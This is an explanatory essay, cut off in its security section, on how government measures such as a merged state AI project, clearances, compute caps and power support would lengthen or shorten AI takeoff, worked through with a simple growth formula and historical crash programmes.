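# How government intervention would change the speed of AI takeoff

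## What does it mean for a government to change the speed of AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing AI research largely by themselves to far surpassing human experts. It is driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, explains that if AI speeds up research, the results let developers run more AI systems, and faster and more capable ones, which speeds up research again. Progress could then be faster than exponential, because the growth rate would rise with capability. The report adds that frictions usually slow such growth long before it runs away, and that nobody yet knows at what point they would do so in automated AI research.

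A government could change how long AI takeoff lasts, although forecasts often treat its speed as a property of the technology. AI research happens inside companies, on chips that draw power from a national grid, under laws that a government can change. A government can merge the developers, require security clearances for their work, or cap their research. It can also help them get more compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs for training and use. Some of these actions could speed takeoff up, and others could slow it down.

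### Where takeoff begins and ends

The two milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Takeoff begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Takeoff ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

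In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), human researchers remain useful after AI automates coding because of their "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. AI matches the best human at this only at a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. The time between the two milestones depends on how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows the work, how good the AI's taste is when it automates coding, and how quickly that taste improves.

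Other forecasters use a different starting point for takeoff. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines takeoff as the period from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence. A one-year takeoff under that definition covers a different stretch of development from a one-year takeoff that begins with the Automated Coder.

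### Start, length and the last stretch

People who say that a policy would "slow AI down" may mean that takeoff would start later, that it would last longer, or that progress would be slower in its final and most dangerous months. One of these can change without the others. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That changed his forecast of when takeoff would start, but by itself it implies nothing about how many months the rest will take.

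A government could delay the start of AI takeoff without slowing takeoff itself. If it froze everything for a year, including chip factories, takeoff would begin a year late and then run exactly as it would have done. If it stopped frontier research for a year but let companies go on building data centres, takeoff would also begin late, but developers would enter it with far more compute, so it could be shorter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, describes a milder trade-off, in which limits that begin before the Automated Coder milestone delay that milestone but lengthen takeoff itself by less than limits that begin later.

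Two rules could also add the same number of months to takeoff but slow its final stretch by very different amounts. The same proposals include fixed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, which leave less for improving the models. Most of the resulting delay comes at relatively low capability levels. Another option would let companies use models to assist their research only if those models finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with fixed shares, that rule allows faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability. The AI Futures Project cares most about the final stretch, where it expects both the risk of going too fast and the usefulness of AI for safety work to be greatest.

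### Why speed and intervention depend on each other

Governments respond to the speed of AI takeoff, and their responses change that speed, much as drivers choose routes by how fast traffic is moving and their choices change how fast it moves. Economists call such a quantity endogenous, meaning that the system under study produces it. An exogenous quantity comes from outside the system, as weather does for traffic.

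Takeoff speed determines whether officials have time to notice a takeoff, debate it and intervene. A short one may be over before they agree on what is happening. A law that takes two years to draft and pass cannot shape an 18-month takeoff unless drafting began beforehand. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" facing risks that will compound quickly. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes him from the same essay as saying that legislation "moves very slowly".

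Governments in turn influence the speed of takeoff. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research is led by AI and how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the company would expect these figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, which means deliberately moderating how fast frontier capability advances. Expecting a rule can also affect speed, because a developer that foresees a cap next year has a reason to hurry this year, even if the cap never comes.

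Published forecasts mostly leave out the effect of government intervention. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary material implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed no such adjustment. It now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Genewein and colleagues likewise put legal and regulatory constraints outside their scope. This is a sensible way to isolate the technology, but readers who want to know what will actually happen have to add the effect of governments separately.

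### Four kinds of intervention

AI research depends on compute, the share of that compute developers spend on making models more capable (the research share), people and their ideas, and the AI models that already assist the work. Interventions fall into four kinds, based on what the government does, and each affects some of these inputs before others.

| Kind of intervention | Typical measures | Input it touches first |
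|---|---|---|
| State project | Merging developers into one programme under government direction | Compute and people, by pooling them |
| Security and secrecy | Clearances, closed networks, limits on who may know what | People and the flow of ideas |
| Limits on research or release | Caps on the research share, bans on using recent models for research, delayed launches | The research share and the assisting models |
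| Support | Power, land, permits, money | Compute |

The table shows where each kind of intervention acts first, and the effects spread from there. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a national programme would involve, covers the security of data centres, the chip supply chain and energy as well as personnel, so strict security rules can delay compute as much as staff. A limit on release has an ambiguous effect on research, because research stays legal and might even gain the chips that would have served customers. The AI Futures Project lists wider options, including restricting the supply of compute, acting on the human researchers, and making all research public, which would weaken the incentive to do it.

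A government can also act to speed up takeoff and to slow it down at the same time. In an August 2026 policy package, the think tank IFP asks Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America. It also asks the US government to work with China on guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. The data centres would add compute, and the guidelines could later limit its use.

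The state project has the least clear boundaries. In its purest form, the government takes ownership of the companies. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, thought this unlikely in the United States because policymakers are attached to private competition, several of the parent companies are worth over a trillion dollars, and the AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of those businesses. They expected the government to extend its control gradually instead, and sketched thirteen sets of levers it could use, including oversight of daily operations, vetting of customers, requirements on staff, control over compute and the purchase of shares. They called this process soft nationalization, with full ownership as a last resort.

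Their forecast assumes that ordinary legal and financial obstacles would still apply, but a government convinced that AI will decide the balance of power might well overcome them. The concept does not depend on the forecast, however. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model so capable of finding software vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from general release and offered it to selected partners. The article treats the case as a precedent for state rules on access and custody, not as proof that nationalisation is imminent.

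Who directs an AI company's chips, hiring and research plans matters more for takeoff speed than who owns the company. If a company keeps its shareholders but takes government orders on these inputs as part of one merged programme, it is part of a state project in every way that affects its pace. If the government nationalises a company but lets it carry on as before, its pace may not change at all.

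### A simple model of takeoff

To compare such different measures one needs a common scale. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, supplies one in a model built to study why competing developers race. In the version that Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sets out, capability has a score of 0 when the Automated Coder arrives and reaches 1 with top-expert-dominating AI. The score rises at this pace:

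pace = research productivity at the current capability × (research share × compute)^(1/2)

Research productivity represents recursive self-improvement. Gan assumes that it grows tenfold over takeoff, so the final model does research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder with the same compute. The power of one half represents diminishing returns, so four times the research compute gives only twice the pace. Compute doubles every six months, which matches the fourfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs over the past decade, although their figure is for single training runs rather than a company's total compute. In the baseline, a developer uses half its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers, and takeoff lasts 18 months.

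Progress within those 18 months is very uneven. Compute grows eightfold, which gives a 2.8-fold gain after taking the square root, and the tenfold rise in productivity brings the total gain to about 28-fold. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper with the same takeoff path, capability reaches the halfway point only at month 15.1, so the second half takes about three months.

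A short working formula follows from Gan's equation for arrival dates. Productivity depends only on capability, so getting from one milestone to the other takes a fixed amount of accumulated research effort, however long a developer spends on it. Because compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every twelve, and the effort accumulated in T months is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. For the 18-month baseline that comes to 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.828. Now let an intervention multiply the pace at every capability level by a factor M, the speed multiplier, where 1 means no change. Effort then accumulates M times as fast, so that M × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.828, and solving for T gives:

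T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.828/M) months

We can check the formula by halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent. M is then the square root of one half, or 0.707. Dividing 1.828 by 0.707 gives 2.586, and adding 1 gives 3.586. The base-2 logarithm of 3.586 is 1.842, and multiplying that by twelve gives 22.1 months, the figure Gan reports for the same case.

Halving research compute therefore adds about four months to an 18-month takeoff, rather than another eighteen. This is partly because returns diminish, so half the compute still delivers 71 percent of the pace, which would stretch the takeoff to about 25.5 months if nothing else changed. The delay is shorter than that because compute keeps growing, and a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later capability level. For the same reason, even a measure that halved the pace at every level would not double the takeoff's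 length.

| Speed multiplier M | Length of takeoff (months) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36.7 |
| 0.5 | 26.6 |
| 0.707 (half the research share) | 22.1 |
| 1 (baseline) | 18.0 |
| 1.5 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 11.2 |

The delay is also uneven, with nearly all of it coming in the first half of the climb. With half the research share, the developer reaches the halfway point after 18.8 months instead of 15.1, and the second half takes 3.3 months instead of 2.9. This is consistent with what the AI Futures Project expects of fixed compute shares.

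The formula assumes one multiplier for the whole of takeoff. A rule on the age of the models used in research has a larger effect as progress accelerates, so it needs the full equation. The formula also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the government does. New power stations might raise that growth rate, and a restriction on chip supply might lower it. Either would also change the formula's twelve-month doubling.

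### What the 18 months are worth

The baseline length of 1.5 years is an assumption from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project uses the figure there "for the sake of example", after saying that it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan adopts it as a scenario input and says that the numbers are not estimates. According to Gan's summary, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Kokotajlo has written that he trusts the model behind these forecasts less on takeoff speed than on dates, and he does not trust it much on dates.

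The formula is for comparing the effects of interventions, not for forecasting when anything will happen. Even the comparisons depend somewhat on the baseline length of takeoff. Halving the research share adds 2.7 months to a 9-month takeoff, 4.1 months to an 18-month one and 5.4 months to a 36-month one. In all three cases, takeoff gets longer but falls well short of doubling.

Nobody can yet measure the length of takeoff directly, but outsiders have begun to measure the current pace of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR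 had found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The doubling suggests that research is already accelerating at one developer, but it does not show whether takeoff would last 9 months, 18 months or several years.

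## Would pooling compute and talent in one state project speed things up?

A government that wanted AI takeoff to go faster could merge the leading developers into one state project. The project would use all their chips for a single line of research. Its staff would stop repeating one another's work and would share methods that each company now keeps secret. The state could give the project priority for chips and electricity, and the project could stop serving customers and use the freed compute for research.

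The best-known official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It asks Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also calls for a "DX rating", the highest priority in US defence procurement, for the goods that AI development needs. These measures would provide money and supplies without merging the companies, which could go on competing.

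In *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The project would bring together the best scientists and as many AI training chips as possible ("use every GPU we can find"). However, most of the essay defends the project on grounds other than pooling resources, such as protection against Chinese espionage and a legitimate chain of command.

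Some people want pooling without wanting speed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies for reasons of legitimacy, security and safety. The partnership would start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. Others doubt that a merger would be faster. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought accepted that merging compute would speed up American development, but thought that bureaucracy, reduced innovation and China's reaction could cancel the gain.

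### Three developers behind one frontier

The formula from the previous section gives a first estimate of the gain. Suppose three equal developers, each on an 18-month path, merge on the day the Automated Coder arrives. The merged project has three times the compute of any one of them and still devotes half of it to capability research. Because pace rises with the square root of research compute, M is the square root of 3, or 1.73. Dividing 1.828 by 1.73 gives 1.056, and 12 × log₂(2.056) gives a takeoff of about 12.5 months, which is about five and a half months shorter than without the merger.

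The project could also raise its research share from 50 to 95 percent, which would leave 5 percent for safety research and nothing for customers. Research compute would then be 5.7 times what one developer had, M would be 2.39, and takeoff would last about 9.8 months.

A single developer could get part of that gain without a merger. If it moved all its customer compute into research, it would finish in 14.6 months. Developers have a strong reason not to do this, since customers help pay for the chips. A state project that dropped its customers would have to replace their money with public funds. This replacement is already assumed, because in the formula, compute keeps doubling every six months.

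Most of the time saved comes early. After the merger, the project reaches the halfway point of the capability scale in month 10.2 instead of month 15.1, and the second half takes 2.3 months instead of 2.9. Even with the research share at 95 percent, the second half still takes 1.9 months. Pooling would therefore bring the most dangerous capabilities much sooner, but it would shorten the second half by only about a month at most.

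A merger would speed up takeoff more if the developers had equal compute than if one were well ahead. If the largest holds half the combined compute, absorbing its rivals only doubles its compute, and takeoff lasts 14.4 months.

Starting late also reduces the gain. If the merger takes effect six months into takeoff, the total is 13.9 months, and if it takes effect after a year, the total is 15.7 months. Aschenbrenner similarly writes in Situational Awareness that if a government project is inevitable, an earlier one seems better, because building a functioning merged laboratory takes time.

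### What developers already share

The worked example assumes that each of the three developers had progressed without learning from the others. Gan assumes the same in the standard version of the model, where every laboratory has its own frontier and keeps its findings private. Real developers learn a great deal from each other. They read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and can train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. The economist Sebastien Laye points out in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that nearly all leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

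A merger adds less when developers already benefit from each other's research. If each of the three developers gets half as much benefit from a rival's research compute as from its own, each progresses as though it had twice its own compute, and the merger raises that to three times. M falls from 1.73 to 1.22 and takeoff lasts 15.8 months, so the merger saves about two months. Nobody has measured how much developers actually benefit from rivals' compute.

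The fraction probably changes over time. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that developers had begun to keep secret the kind of algorithmic ideas they had published a couple of years before. If they now share less, a merger would spread more new ideas among them. Most of the benefit would come from running the strongest developer's methods on the weaker developers' chips. The strongest developer would gain only the ideas it lacked. The worked example holds only if this transfer is complete, because a third of the chips counts as a third of the research effort only if those chips run methods as good as the rest.

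### Why three times the researchers may not triple progress

Perhaps the most intuitive argument for a merger is that it would end duplicated work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory doing everything twice makes twice as many goods, but two research teams that describe the same algorithm have produced only one. Three rival companies surely run many of the same experiments, and one project could run each of them once.

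Trammell's main argument is less favourable to pooling. Adding researchers speeds up progress only if they can split the research into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and chips or the ability to use them in parallel.

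Two things limit how much extra chips and researchers can speed up AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning some computations must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes as long as its longest chain of steps, and reducing that time requires faster chips or better methods. The second is that researchers must coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid overlapping plans, learn from each other's results and divide the promising directions sensibly among themselves.

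Most models of takeoff, including Gan's, have diminishing returns but no such ceiling. In Gan's equation, more research compute always raises the pace, however much a developer already has. If Trammell is right, a developer that had reached its ceiling would gain little from its rivals' chips until it found better ways to use them. A merged project might reach that ceiling sooner than a developer growing normally, because a merger triples the inputs at once, while the tools for coordinating them improve gradually.

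This objection is weaker for AI researchers than for human ones. New copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and immediately share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large, one-time increase in how many can work together. That would help a merged project early in takeoff, although the project can still reach the new limit later as the number of AI researchers grows.

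Trammell also suggests finding the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and seeing when additional agents mostly duplicate work. The answer would bear directly on the value of a merger, but Trammell describes the question as barely studied.

Gan's power of one half is also an assumption, not an estimate. The next table shows how much the result depends on that power, on what developers already share, and on the date of the merger. In every row, takeoff without a merger still lasts 18 months.

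| Three equal developers merge | Length of takeoff (months) |
|---|---|
| Standard assumptions | 12.5 |
| No diminishing returns to research compute (power of 1) | 10.4 |
| Steeper diminishing returns (power of one quarter) | 14.5 |
| Each already gets half the benefit of its rivals' research | 15.8 |
| Merger takes effect after 6 months | 13.9 |
| Merger takes effect after 12 months | 15.7 |

The unfavourable assumptions can also combine. If developers already get half the benefit of each other's research and the merger takes effect after six months, takeoff lasts 16.3 months, so the merger shortens it by less than two months.

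### One project or several sets of ideas

Competing developers repeat each other's work, but they also try different approaches. When nobody knows which approach will work, three independent research directors may find the right one sooner than a single director would. Forethought lists reduced innovation as one reason a merged American project might be slower.

Relying on AI systems to do the research could make this worse. Trammell notes that copies of one model share biases, and suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Three companies use at least three families of models, each with its own biases. A merged project that picked the best model and ran a million copies of it would lose that variety. It could avoid this by continuing to use all three families, or by training its models to think differently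 from one another, which Trammell expects to become possible.

### Whether compute or people are scarcer

A merger pools chips and people, and how much it speeds up research depends on which of them limits research. If chips are scarce, the extra ones help immediately. If research taste is scarce, the merged project gains skilled people but can pursue only a limited number of their ideas. During takeoff the two limits are hard to separate, because AI systems do much of the research and run on the same chips as the experiments, so compute determines the number of both workers and experiments.

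Developers behave as if compute is scarce. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its November 2026 digest *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. This supports the idea that pooled chips would be used, but it doesn't show how much faster research would go, because companies also buy chips to serve paying customers. The few estimates of how easily additional researchers can make up for missing compute conflict, and they are consistent with a power well above or well below one half.

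### How big a US project could get

Berg and Ho (2025) give the most detailed estimate of a state project's size in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI. They imagine a US project that consolidates private compute and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo programmes did at their peaks. That share was 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year today, and 0.8 percent for Apollo, or about $244 billion.

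Berg and Ho estimate in two ways how large a training run a state project could carry out. If the project spent $244 billion a year for three years, mostly on chips whose performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, it could carry out a run of about 1.2×10²⁹ operations in 100 days. If it instead gathered the AI chips likely to be in the United States by the end of 2027, equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, it could reach about 3×10²⁹. They settle on 2×10²⁹, around 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote and 10,000 times that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

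The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Berg and Ho do not expect power to be the main obstacle, because American companies had already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity for 2027. The government could direct much of that capacity to the project.

Private spending has since caught up with parts of this scenario. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. The Apollo-sized budget is six times that, but if Anthropic's spending grew fourfold each year, it would pass that budget in about 16 months. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is planned at 7.5 gigawatts, as much power as Berg and Ho gave the whole state project. The state could still contribute by combining the companies'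 compute and talent in one project.

Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone, with no additional spending, would bring compute scaling forward by about a year, because it would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. In the takeoff formula, that makes M between 2 and 2.24 and shortens an 18-month takeoff by roughly seven months, to between 11.2 and 10.3 months. With Apollo-scale spending as well, they estimate that scaling would come forward by a total of about two years. At fourfold yearly growth, that means sixteen times the compute and a takeoff of 6.5 months, if all the compute were available on the first day.

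A state project that began with takeoff would probably gain little speed from building new data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. The AI company xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that cluster was much smaller, at about 300 megawatts. The project would therefore do most of its work on existing chips and buildings, and much of what its new budget paid for would arrive near the end of takeoff or too late.

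A state project could also carry out a very large training run without speeding up research. Berg and Ho's figure assumes that the project's chips spend 100 days on one model, during which they cannot run other experiments. Developers normally run a series of increasingly large trials before such a run, to find out what fails at each size. Berg and Ho call these trials a bottleneck that money may not remove, and suggest that they are part of the reason GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, took more time and work to train than expected. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could also cut off the chip supply just when a government most wanted the project.

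### The Defense Production Act

The US government's most likely legal tool for merging compute is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence. It lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept defence contracts ahead of other work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how this could produce a merger without nationalisation. If the government claimed most of the available compute for its own project, nobody else would have enough left to train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

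The Act has this role in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project about a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and transfer most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. This 2.5-fold increase gives an M of 1.58, which would cut an 18-month takeoff to 13.3 months if OpenBrain used its research compute as before. But this is the scenario's slowdown ending, and the merger allows OpenBrain to be careful. It brings in outside safety researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning humans can read. The scenario stops short of state ownership. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team does not predict full nationalisation.

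The Defense Production Act gives the government less power than some plans assume. Berg and Ho propose using it to requisition electricity from power plants near the project, but Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government would have to rely on priority orders and allocation instead, and on Congress to keep the Act in force. The Act's authorities lapsed for some weeks in late 2025, and most were then set to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years but add conditions to the priority and allocation powers, which a merger would need.

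In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its models, Lawfare reported. Anthropic resisted because it did not want its models used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A company can object to an order for something it does not already make, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. That limit suggests chips would be easier to pool than research. Cloud companies already sell computing time, so the government could order more of it and ask for priority, but no company sells its unpublished methods or the right to direct its scientists.

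### What past crash programmes show

Supporters of a state project often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The United States launched its full-scale effort in December 1941 and tested a bomb about three and a half years later, in July 1945. The project's priority rating put its orders ahead of almost everything else in the war economy. Its engineers developed several ways of enriching uranium at once and worked on more than one bomb design, so they had an alternative when the original plutonium design failed in 1944.

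Those three and a half years don't include the project's slow start. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt led to a committee in 1939, but Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for funding and at first received only $6,000. Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, believed official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. An argument for a state project that cites the speed of the finished organisation should also count the time it took to create it.

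Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is a better precedent for government acceleration without a merger, because the competing companies stayed separate throughout. It began in May 2020 and backed six main vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies. It paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that trials and manufacturing could run side by side. Regulators authorised two vaccines by the end of the year, although development had usually taken many years. The government had hoped for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took an advance order worth $1.95 billion but no federal money for development.

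Laye wants to organise AI development like Warp Speed, with the government setting goals, coordinating compute and providing security while private laboratories do the research. Laye is certain that this would produce, within a year, an AI able to compress ten years of AI progress into one. One successful vaccine programme doesn't justify that certainty. Warp Speed removed financial risk and waiting time from a process whose steps its managers already knew, but AI developers don't yet know all the steps they need.

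Case histories cannot show what would have happened without the programme. *America, Jump-Started*, a 2023 study by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat of US research funding in the Second World War, comes closer to showing this. The government's Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, medicine and many other subjects. The study compares local clusters of invention, each a technology field within a county, by how much of this funding they received. The heavily funded clusters went on to produce more patents until at least the 1970s, and gained high-technology jobs and new companies.

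This is good evidence that a burst of public research money can have large and lasting effects. It is much weaker evidence about pooling, because the office spread its contracts over many independent organisations and the study measures growth over decades rather than the time needed to reach one goal. A comparison between places also cannot fully separate new invention from invention that moved to the places that received funding.

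Another weakness of the famous cases is that people remember them because they worked. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-led attempt to build computers for AI, began in 1982 and ended a decade later with little commercial success. The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, founded in 1980 to replace imported oil, closed in 1986 far short of its production targets. Even the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in the same chapter that calls for a Manhattan-style programme, describes the results of China's sustained state support for technology as mixed. A fair test would include every government crash programme and count how many beat the pace people expected without them.

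Governments also tend to start such programmes when success already looks near. A British report had concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible before the United States committed to building one, and the COVID-19 vaccines drew on years of earlier work on coronaviruses and messenger RNA. Some of the speed that observers credit to the state may be due to this earlier science.

AI also starts with far more funding than the atomic bomb did. The government multiplied the resources behind the bomb many thousands of times, from Fermi's $6,000 to 0.4 percent of GDP. AI developers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year each, and Berg and Ho estimate that a merger would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five.

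## How much would bureaucracy and secrecy slow a state project?

A state project could waste much of its effort and still be faster than the companies it replaced. When three equal developers merge on the first day, the speed multiplier M is 1.73 and takeoff lasts about 12.5 months instead of 18. If committees, clearances and secrecy then make the project's research 25 percent less productive at every capability level, M falls to 1.30 and takeoff lasts about 15.2 months, so the project loses about half the time it had saved. With a productivity loss of about 42 percent, M returns to 1 and the merger saves no time. With a loss of 50 percent, takeoff lasts 19.6 months, longer than if the companies had stayed separate.

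The loss that cancels the gain depends on how much the merger had to offer in the first place.

| Version of the merger | M from pooling | Productivity loss that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal developers | 1.73 | 42% |
| The same, with 95 percent of compute on research | 2.39 | 58% |
| Largest developer holds half the combined compute | 1.41 | 29% |
| Steeper diminishing returns (power of one quarter) | 1.32 | 24% |
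| Each already gets half the benefit of its rivals' research | 1.22 | 18% |

In the last row, modest bureaucracy is enough to make the merger a mistake, and a 25 percent loss would lengthen takeoff to 19 months.

### Months lost in the merger itself

Before a state project can speed anything up, lawyers have to settle who owns what, managers have to choose whose models and code to keep, and engineers have to move work between data centres that use different chips. At worst, all research stops in the meantime. New chips would keep arriving, though, so a stop at the beginning lengthens takeoff by less than the length of the stop. In Gan's model, a standstill would have to last about 9.9 months to cancel the whole gain from pooling.

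A shorter disruption can cancel it too if a lasting loss of productivity follows. The table assumes a reorganisation of six months.

| Research during the first six months | Takeoff with no lasting loss (months) | Takeoff with a lasting 25% loss (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged project works from the first day | 12.5 | 15.2 |
| Developers work separately at half their normal pace | 14.8 | 17.0 |
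| All research stops | 15.7 | 18.0 |

Six months is a plausible guess. Google announced in April 2023 that it would combine its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and released the first Gemini model less than eight months later. But nobody knows how soon either laboratory would have produced a similar model alone. The two already had the same owner, and merging rival companies under government direction would be harder. In Belfield's plan for an allied partnership, the remaining projects join only in the fourth phase. Belfield expects that building the partnership and the plan's other institutions may take years or decades.

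A government could avoid most of this loss by reorganising before the Automated Coder arrives. The disruption might then delay the start of takeoff, but the project would enter takeoff ready to work.

### Clearances, foreign staff and resignations

The US government already closely controls defence contractors that it does not own. It issues their security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreign nationals and places its own employees in their facilities (Bostrom, 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). The same rules would disrupt AI laboratories more than they disrupt arms makers. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals. A top-secret clearance can take many months even for a US citizen. The project would lose many of its researchers for much of an 18-month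 takeoff if it required clearances from the first day, and would run a greater risk of espionage if it waived them.

Other people might leave by choice. Bostrom suggests that the leaders, staff and investors of today's AI companies would like a nationalised project less than one that kept private ownership. A government can requisition computing time but can't easily make scientists stay, and those who leave take knowledge that nobody has written down.

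How much these departures slow research depends on what humans still contribute. At the start of takeoff AI already does the software engineering, so the main loss would be research taste. Losing a third of the staff might matter a great deal if the people with the best judgement were among those who left, and little otherwise. The loss should also shrink as AI develops research taste, but this would shorten takeoff only slightly, because most of its months are spent at the lower capability levels. If departures cut productivity by 25 percent only until the halfway point of the capability scale, takeoff would last 14.6 months, compared with 15.2 if the loss were permanent.

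### Procurement and slow decisions

Government purchasing rules protect taxpayers and losing bidders, but following them takes time. In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon, which had also bid, challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. The dispute lasted longer than the baseline takeoff. Congress can let the president waive such rules, as it did for war contracts in December 1941.

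Decisions about research direction are a different problem, because they recur throughout takeoff and each delay matters more as takeoff proceeds. If research waits two weeks for a committee to approve a change of direction, the delay equals about 5 percent of the 10.2 months the merged project needs for the first half of the capability scale, and about 20 percent of the 2.3 months it needs for the second. AI researchers could work on something else while they waited, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. But a procedure that is tolerable at the start may become one of the main limits on speed near the end, unless officials delegate the decision or let AI systems prepare it.

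### What high security requires

RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop. In 2024 it applied them to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 stops most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. Level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, involving about a thousand specialists, several years of work and up to $1 billion.

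Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had yet reached level 3. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner complained that the companies compared their security to that of "random tech startups" rather than important defence projects.

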